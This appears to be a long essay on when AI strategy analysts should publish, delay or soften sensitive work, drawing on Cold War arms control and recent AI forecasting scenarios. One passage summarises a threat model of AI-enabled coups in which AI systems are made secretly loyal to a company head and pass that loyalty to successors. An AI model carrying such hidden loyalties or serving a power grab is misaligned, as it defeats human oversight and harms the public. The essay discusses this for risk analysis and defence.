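Missile defence was a harder case, because the danger of a purely defensive weapon is not obvious. If a country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival may build more missiles for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. American scientists explained this to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons that began in 1957. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*, the Americans argued in 1964 that defences would not stop a determined adversary and would stimulate an arms race, and they proposed a treaty to limit them. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government.

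The physicist Murray Gell-Mann wrote one of the American papers with Jack Ruina, who was or had been head of the Pentagon's research agency, and Carl Kaysen, a former White House official. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that they showed it to the Soviet delegation before circulating it more widely. The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967 (Gell-Mann misremembers the year as 1965). In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide defences.

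The evidence that the scientists made the difference is thin. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* tests the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's claim that they had significant influence. It finds only weak evidence that they changed their government's view, and finds it just as likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits without being convinced that missile defence was dangerous.

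Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, objects more broadly that the superpowers would not have kept racing to build more accurate missiles through the 1970s and 1980s if they had mainly wanted to remove the advantage of striking first. Schelling himself complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Cameron thinks the superpowers used arms control largely to preserve their own dominance. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for instance, made it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which both Washington and Moscow wanted to prevent. Jervis, writing as the Cold War was ending, similarly credited progress in arms control more to the Soviet Union's internal changes than to intellectual ingenuity.

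These interests can explain why the superpowers wanted agreements, but they don't fully explain why they chose to limit defences. Ideas may have shaped the terms of a deal that both governments already had reasons to make. If so, explaining a strategy to a rival can help when the rival also wants an agreement, but it won't make the rival want one.

The Soviet case is also weak evidence for publishing, because the Americans made their argument in private conversations. Public work mattered more for developing the argument and spreading it among Western experts. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control, and its *Prefatory Note* (1960) said that nobody could have assembled papers of such range and quality a year earlier. The editor had noticed more and better public discussion only since late 1959.

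A published book could also reach a politician whom no scientist had thought to brief. In a preface to *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling describes a visit from a former British defence minister who said the book had greatly helped his thinking. The visitor had learned from it that enemies could have both conflicting and common interests in the same dispute, a more basic idea than any Schelling had guessed. Some officials who talk about winning the AI race may need to hear the equally basic point that both countries could lose it.

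### Who gets to choose the risks?

Threatening to sabotage foreign AI projects exposes a government's own citizens to retaliation, and racing to build AI exposes people everywhere to the danger of losing control of it. Citizens therefore have a claim to judge these choices, even if experts could make them well in private. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, calls openness in government a prerequisite for democratic self-rule.

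The argument from legitimacy is that citizens need enough information to reject a policy before their government is committed to it. This requires more than the public persuasion that Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind. Kantrowitz thought the debate over missile defence did not meet this standard. Because the government classified the ways an enemy could defeat the system, the public heard only rival authorities offering conflicting interpretations of secrets.

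Foreigners can also read what a government publishes for its citizens. According to Aftergood, Kristin Lord warns in a book on transparency that information about a state's military capabilities may reveal its weakness and encourage a stronger state to attack. She adds that some disputes come from real conflicts of interest, which disclosure will not resolve.

Her warning applies mainly to operational details, which voters rarely need. They can decide whether their country should threaten sabotage without learning how to disable a cooling system. But they cannot judge the threat without some idea of whether it would work, and an honest answer might reveal that the country is vulnerable or bluffing.

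Openness may also produce bad decisions. Bostrom mentions technocrats who fear that a wide public debate on AI would generate "more heat than light", as they believe the European debate on genetically modified crops did. Advocates of direct democracy reply that programmers, executives and government insiders have their own narrow interests. These concerns are compatible, since public debate about AI could be both ill-informed and necessary.

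Some AI strategists made the case for openness more strongly in 2026. In July, *AI 2040: Plan A* called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, told Axios in *First look* that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model). This would let outsiders check the companies' work. He also thought it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience unlikely to listen. Sam McCandlish likewise put openness ahead of commercial secrecy when he defended Anthropic's compute disclosure.

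Kokotajlo's defence of recommending unpopular policies applies well to a proposal for restraint, since little happens if the audience ignores it. The defence is less reassuring for a proposal to race, because the wrong audience may adopt it. His case for transparency would also extend well beyond strategy, to the methods companies use to train their models.

### Which kinds of openness are dangerous?

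Bostrom's 2017 analysis treats each kind of openness separately. He worries most that sharing algorithms and code would leave AI developers differing in little except computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the frontier, and the leader would lose the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner hoped a long lead would provide.

The table gives his assessment of each kind of openness, with an example of similar material that a strategy paper might contain.

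| Subject of openness | Bostrom's assessment | Similar material in a strategy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it reveals little else | How officials could mistake an AI accident for an attack |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally welcome | What a government would do with a lead |
| Capabilities and expectations | Mixed | Estimates of a rival's progress or of a compute overhang |
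| Science and code | Good in the near term, but could tighten a later race | A method of training AI with fewer chips |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, draws a simpler division between technical information, such as code and research papers, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and timelines. She reads Bostrom as saying that openness about strategic information is probably beneficial. This overstates his support for openness about forecasts. Bostrom welcomes openness about goals, but thinks openness about capabilities and expectations could either help society prepare or make the race worse.

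Much writing about AI races belongs in that mixed category. Bostrom views openness about goals favourably, but he is discussing developers who disclose their own. A company that shows it would share the benefits of AI gives competitors less reason to fear its success, which lowers enmity. An American analyst who describes China's goals is forecasting someone else's, and even one who describes American goals cannot commit the government to them.

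Bostrom was also writing about what developers reveal while building AI, so his scheme does not obviously cover methods of sabotage. A list of a data centre's weak points is a kind of risk analysis, but it clearly fails his condition that openness about risks should not reveal too much else.

The effects of openness also depend on what developers still need. If each has to make every discovery alone, a large organisation has a disproportionate advantage. If they share their research and only one insight is missing, Bostrom thinks a group's chance of finding it may be roughly proportional to its size. If one laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 other people work alone, proportional chances mean the laboratory wins half the time. If chances instead rise with the square of a group's size, it wins 99 percent of the time. Openness therefore helps small groups most when there is a compute overhang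 and a single new algorithm would be enough to exploit it.

This is a problem for Kokotajlo's plan, which relies on international limits to stop people from exploiting the algorithms it would make public. If those limits failed, the same transparency could produce the close race that Bostrom feared.

Bostrom considers being open now and closing later, since much of today's information will have spread anyway before the final stage of the race. But he argues that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness now is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

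### Openness as a norm

At the end of his earlier work on information hazards, Bostrom describes two ways to respond to them. People could decide more carefully which knowledge to pursue and share, or they could commit to free inquiry and free speech and accept the harm that some true information will do, on the grounds that the alternative would probably be worse. He does not choose between them, but he observes that the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard.

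Withholding a paper poses a norm hazard. People report the truth partly because they expect others to do the same, and each convenient exception weakens that expectation. If a respected institute withholds a study of sabotage, other institutes may find it easier to withhold studies that merely embarrass their funders. Readers who learn of this may wonder what the published studies leave out. An analyst could therefore do damage by withholding a paper even if they are right that the paper itself would do more harm than good.

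Secrecy damages the norm of openness, but an author still has to weigh that damage against the harm that publication might do. A single measurement like Fermi's could justify an exception. Breit's system for withholding fission papers limited the damage to the norm, because authors knew what the editors were doing and could expect eventual publication and credit.

Bostrom's concern includes truthful reporting as well as the search for truth, and an analyst can do one without the other. An analyst who says that a paper omits a chapter on sabotage is reporting truthfully, but rewriting the paper's conclusion to sound less alarming would not be truthful reporting.

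## What have AI strategy authors held back, delayed or softened?

AI strategy authors have shared some documents only with colleagues, delayed sequels, asked readers not to publicize drafts, and cut details or odd-sounding passages. When they explain why, they sometimes cite information hazards, but more often they give other reasons, such as unfinished work or a wish to be taken seriously.

### Documents that stayed among colleagues

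A source told Wei Dai that a fair amount of discussion about AGI strategy and governance was not public. Much of it took a long time to become coherent enough for a paper or book. People also kept some of it private because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each release something and the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Dai does not say how much was unpublished for each reason.

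Dai then obtained a small sample of the documents, which Dai thought was fairly representative. The documents all seemed to assume that developers could make AGI both safe and competitive by spending a reasonable amount on safety. On that assumption, the main task is to stop anyone from gaining a lead by spending too little. Technical safety researchers, meanwhile, were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount would be enough, in which case governments would eventually have to cooperate to stop, limit or slow AI development.

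This is a large gap, because a treaty that made everyone spend generously on safety would solve the governance researchers' problem but not the technical researchers'. Secrecy can't fully explain it, since Armstrong and colleagues' race model is public and makes the same optimistic assumption. In that model, a team that takes every precaution never causes a disaster. Still, fewer technical researchers could object to the documents because they were kept private.

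One person who replied to Dai had the same impression of governance researchers, with Bostrom as an exception, but had no simple answer for how to close the gap between the two groups. A separate reply, which also agreed with Dai, suggested convincing safety researchers at places such as OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, who could pass the message on. Dai doubted it would be that simple. At least one person had left a safety organisation partly because they had decided the problem was too hard. Another had told Dai privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to safe, competitive AI, and as far as Dai knew had never written this publicly. Technical researchers were apparently keeping their doubts quiet too. Dai suggested another private forum, where people could discuss such doubts more frankly.

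Other replies disputed parts of this account. One reader had a very different impression but dropped the disagreement because they thought settling it would require discussing specific people. Another, roughly midway between Dai and the typical governance researcher, put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10 percent, and the chance of a version that resisted correction at about 6 percent. They gave the extreme cooperation Dai wanted about a 5 percent chance. They wanted more people to work on it, but were happy for a good share of governance researchers to continue with milder proposals, which would also build credibility.

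Dai disclosed an assumption that the documents had in common, but did not quote them or name their authors. One reply praised this way of making the most useful private information public.

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most of its new research internal by default, unless it specifically decided to release it, partly to avoid speeding up AI capabilities. That policy concerned technical research, and the institute has since published work on strategy, including Abecassis's critique of MAIM.

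### A report with limited promotion

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy drafted a long forecast of when developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and estimated when someone would be willing to pay for that computation.

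Cotra made *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) available in an online folder and asked for feedback, but she also asked people not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting only its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. Her stated reasons, neither of which was an information hazard, were that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and that the report might well contain errors.

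Cotra gave a fuller explanation the following May in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), when the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked when she would finish the report. She said that she had been burned out and that preparing the report for Open Philanthropy's website had not seemed worthwhile. She added that several people she respected thought "making it seem too official would be an info hazard", because somebody in the technology industry might tweet a slick report and encourage more investment in AI capabilities. She was not fully convinced of this herself.

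The two explanations are compatible, but anyone who read only the 2020 request would have seen it as quality control. Cotra also described a hazard that came more from the report's official appearance than from its contents. In Bostrom's terms, this was mostly a signaling hazard, because investors would have taken an official report as evidence that a serious foundation believed the forecast. When Filan next asked about the forecast itself, Cotra answered on a public podcast that her median date was about 2050.

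Cotra's own model shows how such a forecast could help fulfill itself. When she raised the amount developers were willing to spend from $1 billion to $100 billion, the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3 to 10 percent. When she kept the starting amount at $1 billion but had it double every year instead of every two and a half years, the chance by 2036 rose from 20 to 25 percent. A report that persuaded investors to spend more would therefore make early arrival more likely, but only a very large increase in spending would change the forecast much.

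The forecast did not keep a low profile for long. By the end of August 2021, Holden Karnofsky had published *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, on Cold Takes, in which he called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew. Open Philanthropy later listed the report among its staff's key writings on AI, and more than 100 later posts and comments on two related forums linked to Cotra's announcement. Her request allowed all of this, since she had invited detailed discussion and discouraged only superficial sharing. It is unknown whether the request kept the forecast away from any investor.

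### A sequel four years late

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells a story of AI's future year by year from 2022, with each year's account assuming that the earlier ones came true. Kokotajlo said he was posting the story up to 2026 first because feedback would help him write 2027 and later years, and that he would continue until the story reached an end such as extinction or utopia.

The next instalment, *AI 2027*, did not appear until April 2025. Kokotajlo said in his introduction, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had intended to write all the way to AGI and beyond but had "chickened out". He did not explain why, so the remark is not evidence that he feared an information hazard.

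Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives another reason for the delay. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the first scenario, and he was not free to speculate publicly as he liked while he worked there. He left in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to produce the sequel. His job can explain the delay only after the first year.

Because of the delay, *AI 2027* gave readers less than two years to prepare for the events of 2027. A sequel in 2021 would have given them more than five, but they would have had less reason to take it seriously. Alexander wrote that by 2025 someone could mistake Kokotajlo's old predictions for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years, and this record was part of the case for reading the new ones.

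### Who read the drafts

The AI Futures Project made little effort to keep *AI 2027* private before release. Its website announced an early 2025 release, and staff invited anyone interested in reviewing the scenario to contact them. According to the project's *About Us* page, hundreds of people reviewed the text. About 80 agreed to be named, including Cotra, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who has argued that warnings of imminent AGI backfired. Abecassis contributed ideas early on and wrote an alternative branch of the story. A separate forecasting group, FutureSearch, supplied independent estimates.

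The team also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. After publication, the project offered $100 for each error a reader found, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

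The page presents all this as a way to improve the forecast and doesn't mention a check for information hazards. With hundreds of reviewers, somebody may well have raised one informally. But a team can't reliably withhold a draft that hundreds of people have seen, so anyone testing whether a scenario was dangerous would need to start with a much smaller group.

The project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also had critics before release. One part-time consultant spent most of their work for the project over a year criticizing it and suggesting improvements, and later wrote that the team had addressed only some of the points. The project gave Axios the finished essay first, which is a normal way to get attention and the opposite of limiting promotion.

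### Invented names, disclaimers and cuts

*AI 2027* calls its leading American company OpenBrain, which its authors say was to avoid singling out a real one. The Chinese company is called DeepCent. One critic thought that readers such as Vice President Vance would inevitably take the two for OpenAI and DeepSeek. If so, the invented names were a courtesy that did little to make the scenario more abstract. *AI 2027* is quite specific elsewhere. It places a huge Chinese data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and estimates that stealing OpenBrain's model would speed up Chinese AI research by nearly 50 percent.

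AI 2027 qualifies its forecast, which it describes as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. It says the later events could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. A footnote adds that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this," the authors write, and they say they hope the events will not happen.

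There is no reason to doubt them, but the footnote covers only their intentions. A forecast can be self-fulfilling even if its authors don't want it to come true, and a reader who wants to win a race can use a warning about the race as a plan. The same critic complained that people generally took *AI 2027* as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI.

The 2026 scenario is openly a recommendation, so it would succeed if it became self-fulfilling. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as what the authors think should happen and consider plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the slowdown.

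Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the default date moved from 2027 to 2030 because the team was uncertain and wanted its scenarios to use different dates. He expected superintelligence before 2030, but that year was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. The change could look like an attempt to sound more moderate, but that was not the reason Kokotajlo gave.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo mentioned a possible regret about *AI 2040*. Almost nothing important happens in the scenario until Washington and Beijing make a deal, but he now thought that serious domestic regulation would probably come first and make a deal easier to reach. Opponents of American regulation often say that the United States can't act until China does. The scenario's order of events fits that argument better than Kokotajlo's own view does, though nothing suggests he chose it for that reason.

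The team did soften *AI 2040* in other ways. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander reports that the team moved a discussion of space out of the main text because it worried that policymakers "would get weirded out" by auctions for galaxies. The material remains in an epilogue and a supplement. Colleagues removed "Golden Path", his name for the plan's preferred pace of AI development, and someone warned him against using "UBI" (universal basic income) for what the scenario calls a citizen's dividend. Alexander is not listed as a co-author, although the scenario includes some of his writing. He wrote less of it than of *AI 2027*, and staying off the list let him discuss it more freely and with less public-relations trouble.

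None of these changes was meant to keep dangerous knowledge from anyone. The space material comes closest to a signaling hazard, because the team feared what readers would conclude about them. The release date also moved later and then earlier, but Alexander jokes about this without giving a reason, so it can't be counted as a delay over hazards.

A county government website in Virginia hosts a copy of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) with "Redacted" in its file name. The file name does not show who removed the material or why. The remaining text warns that Chinese components could hide means of surveillance or sabotage in American data centres, and that replacing them would take years. A foreign reader could still learn that the authors considered the supply chain a serious weakness.

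Anthropic, by contrast, said it redacted METR's study because of an information hazard, the risk of helping other developers. But the redacted facts about Anthropic's own research also have commercial value, while a think tank that withholds an argument has no product to protect.

### Sensitive analysis that authors chose to publish

Some authors have published material that they could easily have worried about publishing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him or her and have them build the same loyalty into their successors, eventually including systems used by the military. A few people could also keep the most capable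 AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military systems.

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely people to try to seize power, and all of them can read its work. It also suggests that they might think about seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. That is a reason to remove opportunities early, but it also means that describing them could be an attention hazard.

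Forethought's case for acting early is also a reason to publish. Governments and companies need safeguards before AI can help with a coup, and they can't guard against a threat they haven't considered. Powerful people also have more reason to accept limits while none of them knows who will be able to seize control. Forethought pairs the threats with remedies, such as testing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. Its examples leave the president and the company unnamed, which draws attention to roles instead of individuals.

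*AI 2040* made a similar choice about cheating. Its treaty would require the United States and China to declare their AI chips and put them in data centres that each side could inspect. It estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country training AI on the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Negotiators need these estimates to judge how long a treaty could safely last, but a government planning to cheat could also use them. If it owned two million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, hiding 1.5 percent would give it 30,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations within a few months.

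The team asked for more of this analysis instead of restricting it. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members have different intuitions about covert projects, and invites others to improve the modelling and find new ways to prevent, deter or detect such projects. Kokotajlo argues for such detail more generally because many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody thinks through what would happen step by step, an exercise he calls "scenario scrutiny". This would be hard to do for a treaty if its authors kept their estimates of cheating secret.

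### Decisions that leave no trace

These cases are known because somebody published or talked. Dai had a source, Cotra answered a podcaster's question, and Kokotajlo eventually wrote his sequel and joked about the delay. An analyst who discovers a dangerous way to sabotage an AI project and tells nobody leaves no public record.

Withholding looks rarer than it is because many withheld papers never become known. Suppose analysts write 100 papers, publish 80 and withhold 20 because of hazards, and three of the withheld papers later become known. An outsider who counts these 83 papers will conclude that analysts withhold about 4 percent, when the real figure is 20 percent. The three known cases may also be unusual, since they either leaked or had authors who felt able to discuss them. Even if most of them seem harmless in hindsight, they are weak evidence about the other 17.

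Outsiders can make the opposite mistake of assuming that anything missing from a paper was withheld. One reader of *AI 2040* complained that it omits the obvious possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. The team might have thought this unlikely, run out of time or decided not to encourage it, and the published text would look the same in each case.

People's memories don't settle such questions either. Years after Cotra's draft, two commenters argued about whether she had once wanted people worried about AI to play down their concerns. One had a strong impression that she had, and the other didn't remember that. They asked ChatGPT to search her public writing, then disagreed about whether the caveats it found counted. The first commenter was only about 75 percent confident that the remarks existed in publicly available writing, rather than only in conversations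 or private documents.

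## How can an author decide what to publish?

Withheld papers rarely become known, so an author needs a method for deciding that doesn't depend on earlier examples. A hypothetical paper can show how such a method might work.

Suppose an American analyst has drafted a study of weaknesses in China's most advanced AI project, hoping to persuade Washington that American companies have time to test their AI carefully. In the first chapter, the analyst argues that China is less likely to overtake the United States than many people fear, because the project depends on a few facilities that would be slow to replace. In an appendix, the analyst names the facilities and estimates how long each would take to repair. To hold the reader's attention, the analyst ends by predicting that Chinese leaders will speed up once they see how exposed they are.

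### Would the rival have known anyway?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. Their framework begins with counterfactual possession, which is whether a reader would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it independently or get it from another attacker.

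Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore the possibility that another researcher is about to publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise, each author could justify publishing by pointing to the others. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* makes a similar argument about citations. Each link to a hazard that is already public seems nearly harmless, but together the links make dangerous details easy to find.

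The analyst also can't decide whether to publish just by checking that every sentence has a public source. *Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) describes a 1964 experiment in which the American government asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from open literature. Officials judged the design workable. Readers could likewise learn something new from the analyst's appendix even if every entry in it is already public.

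A reader must also be able to use what they learn. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. For the appendix, that might mean a small state with some skill at sabotage. Readers need much less skill to use a strategic argument, because an official only has to believe it.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they can do something about it. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user. But when a researcher showed in 2003 that an ordinary key could reveal a building's master key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge would help defenders even less, because it doesn't show anyone how to build a better bunker. Large AI facilities are probably more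 like the locks than the software, because their owners can't replace heavy equipment quickly.

In the invented paper, however, the defender is China. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, discuss a similar case, in which information helps a government understand terrorists but could also show the terrorists their own weaknesses. They recommend releasing it when society can make better use of it than the adversary can. They think this is usually true of terrorists, who have only a few strategists, while the country has many academics and think tanks. This is much less likely to be true of China, which has many analysts of its own.

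It is also unclear whether Chinese repairs would be harmful. A supporter of MAIM would regret them, while Mazarr, who wants sabotage to be futile, would probably welcome them. The analyst has to choose between these views to get an answer from the framework.

Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to deliberate misuse. They leave out structural risks, such as military instability, and benefits unrelated to security, and they call the result only one input to a decision. The framework therefore suits the appendix fairly well but is of little help with the closing pages, which contain no knowledge that anyone could misuse.

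### A simple test

The analyst could compare the expected benefit and harm. In the simplest version, which is only an illustration, an author publishes if

benefit > chance that the idea is new to the rival × chance that the rival acts on it × harm.

Suppose the benefit is 10, the harm would be 1,000, and the rival has a 10 percent chance of acting on the idea if it is new. If the idea has a 5 percent chance of being new, the expected harm is 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5, and the author should publish. If it has a 30 percent chance of being new, the expected harm is 30, and the author should not. The expected harm equals the benefit when the chance is 10 percent.

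Reasonable people could disagree about whether the right figure is 5 or 30 percent. An author who thought both equally likely would use the average, 17.5 percent, which gives an expected harm of 17.5, and would withhold the paper. Lewis and colleagues likewise consider uncertainty about a hazard a reason for caution, and they put a high value on reducing that uncertainty. Learning the true figure would be worth 2.5 in this example, because half the time the author would find that the paper was safe enough to publish, for a net gain of 5, and otherwise would still withhold it.

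A more serious fault is that the test favors publication whenever China already knows every weakness in the paper, because the chance of novelty is then zero and so is the expected harm. Chinese officials could still learn that a prominent American institute is studying how to set their project back, and could speed up in response.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a competitor's position in a race affects how cautious it is, even when it learns nothing technical. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have more to lose than people in an experiment and more advisers to restrain them, so the effect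 may not be the same size for them.

A better test adds a second expected harm, which is the chance that the paper changes the rival's expectations, times the chance that the rival acts on the change, times the harm if it does. If those chances are 4 and 50 percent and the harm is again 1,000, the expected harm is 20, twice the benefit, even though the paper contains nothing new. Changing the rival's expectations can also be beneficial. If the first chapter convinced Chinese officials that Washington felt less need to hurry, they might feel less need to hurry too.

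Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but an author can get some idea of them by imagining that a rival had published the same work. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, includes a questionnaire for AI companies with questions about how a company would react if another group had released the work first, and whether it would feel pressure to move faster. An American author could likewise imagine a Chinese institute publishing a list of important American AI facilities with the repair time for each. Washington would probably suspect preparations for an attack, so the author should expect Beijing to suspect the same if a similar list of Chinese facilities were published in the United States.

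### When several people could publish

Even if one analyst is careful, another may release the same material. In this situation, called the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic author decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when everyone is trying to serve the common good.

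Suppose ten analysts could each write the appendix, and releasing it would be a mistake. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 percent.

Real analysts read the same reports and attend the same workshops, so their mistakes are not independent. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance of release would stay at 10 percent. The actual chance is probably between 10 percent and the model's estimate. But the model doesn't account for ambition, and an analyst who wants to be first has an extra reason to judge the appendix safe.

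Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, observes that institutions often catch such mistakes. A researcher can send a promising drug molecule on for testing even if it might have side effects, because many later stages exist to find them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and considers future AI an example of all three. For strategy papers, the later stage is public criticism, which can rebut a bad argument but can't undo the release of a list of facilities.

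Bostrom and colleagues suggest that potential authors could share their evidence and reasoning, though this doesn't work if describing the idea would itself release it. Each could instead correct for optimism without consulting the others, by imagining that the others have all decided against publishing and asking whether publishing still seems wise. In one of their models, the only person who could act should do so whenever the estimated value is above zero, but when four people could act, each should do so only if the estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

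The authors could also follow a group decision even if they disagree with it, a policy Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". They could hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, imagine how the others would vote. In the example, if the authors' errors were independent, at least six of the ten would wrongly vote for release only about once in 7,000 cases.

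A vote of the whole field is rarely practical, but a smaller vote still helps. If each of the ten analysts consults two other people and follows the majority of the three, each analyst's chance of a wrong decision falls from 10 to 2.8 percent, and the chance that at least one publishes falls from 65 to about 25 percent. These figures again assume independent errors, so consulting two close colleagues would help less than consulting two strangers.

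The choice of voters also matters because a vote among people who can carry out a project will lean towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry it out because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the skills. An institute that specializes in sabotage has this bias, since people who think the subject is too dangerous to study don't work there.

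### Can deference entrench silence?

People who defied their colleagues have often turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to them, he would presumably have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle of conformity might not have made history better overall. But they note that people may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also think science now rewards originality so much that the unilateralist's curse may be a greater danger than it was in the past.

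*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, answers that people still face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. Its author wants those who favor silence to argue from specific harms instead of a general principle. That is a sensible demand to make of a think tank, whose funders may want an awkward paper to disappear. A commenter on the post proposes that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", so that a group has independent opinions to combine.

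Giving every reviewer a veto would make it too easy to block a useful paper. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the paper dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote protects against both blocking useful papers and publishing dangerous ones.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for technical research that would make excessive secrecy easier to notice. A committee of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would rule on possible information hazards. Its members would be named, and it would keep a public log. Strategy institutes could copy this procedure, but a log entry about a withheld study of Chinese facilities would give away the idea, so their log might record only how many papers the committee had withheld.

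### Ways to publish part of a paper

An author can also change the paper or the way it reaches readers. Suppose removing the appendix lowers the benefit of the analyst's paper from 10 to 8 and the chance of telling China something new from 30 to 5 percent. On the simple test, the full paper has a net value of 10 − 30 = −20 and the shorter one 8 − 5 = 3.

| Option | What it reduces | What it costs |
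|---|---|---|
| Omit specifics | Practical help to a saboteur or a rival | Readers can't check the claims |
| Consult outsiders | The author's own errors | Time and a risk of leaks |
| Brief officials first | The time a known weakness stays unrepaired | Officials may try to suppress the paper or misuse it |
| Stage the release | The chance of an irreversible mistake | The paper may miss the decision it was meant to inform |
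| Pair the threat with a remedy | The advantage to attackers | More work, which is wasted if nobody adopts the remedy |
| State uncertainty about the rival | Exaggerated fears | A less forceful argument |

Leaving out specifics can satisfy officials without suppressing a whole study. Boyd describes how Sean Gorman, a graduate student, used public information to map the fiber-optic network that connects American industry. At the government's urging, his university had him publish only general summaries. But Shapiro and Siegel complain that published case studies of terrorist finance omit so much that researchers can't link them to particular groups at particular times, or learn how a group's circumstances affect the way it handles money. If the analyst removes the facilities' names, readers will have to take the repair times on trust, and the final pages will be just as alarming.

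Outside readers could check the names in confidence, as long as only a few people do so. If each of 100 people has a 99.5 percent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that somebody leaks it is 39 percent. (Wasil and colleagues give 60 percent, but that is the chance that nobody leaks it.) The chance of a leak is 92 percent with 500 people and 1 percent with two. The first few readers therefore add the most protection against error while keeping the risk of a leak low.

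Briefing officials before publication works best when they can fix the problem. In 2005 ABC News told universities and the government about poor security at campus nuclear reactors six weeks before broadcasting its investigation, which gave them time to improve security. Officials may still oppose publication after a briefing. Months before publishing their study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu presented it to the government and the dairy industry, but the health department still tried to stop the journal from printing it.

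In another case Boyd describes, the editors of the *Progressive* magazine asked the Department of Energy to check an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government went to court to block it, which implicitly confirmed that its contents were valuable. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought people would soon have forgotten the article if the department had declined to comment.

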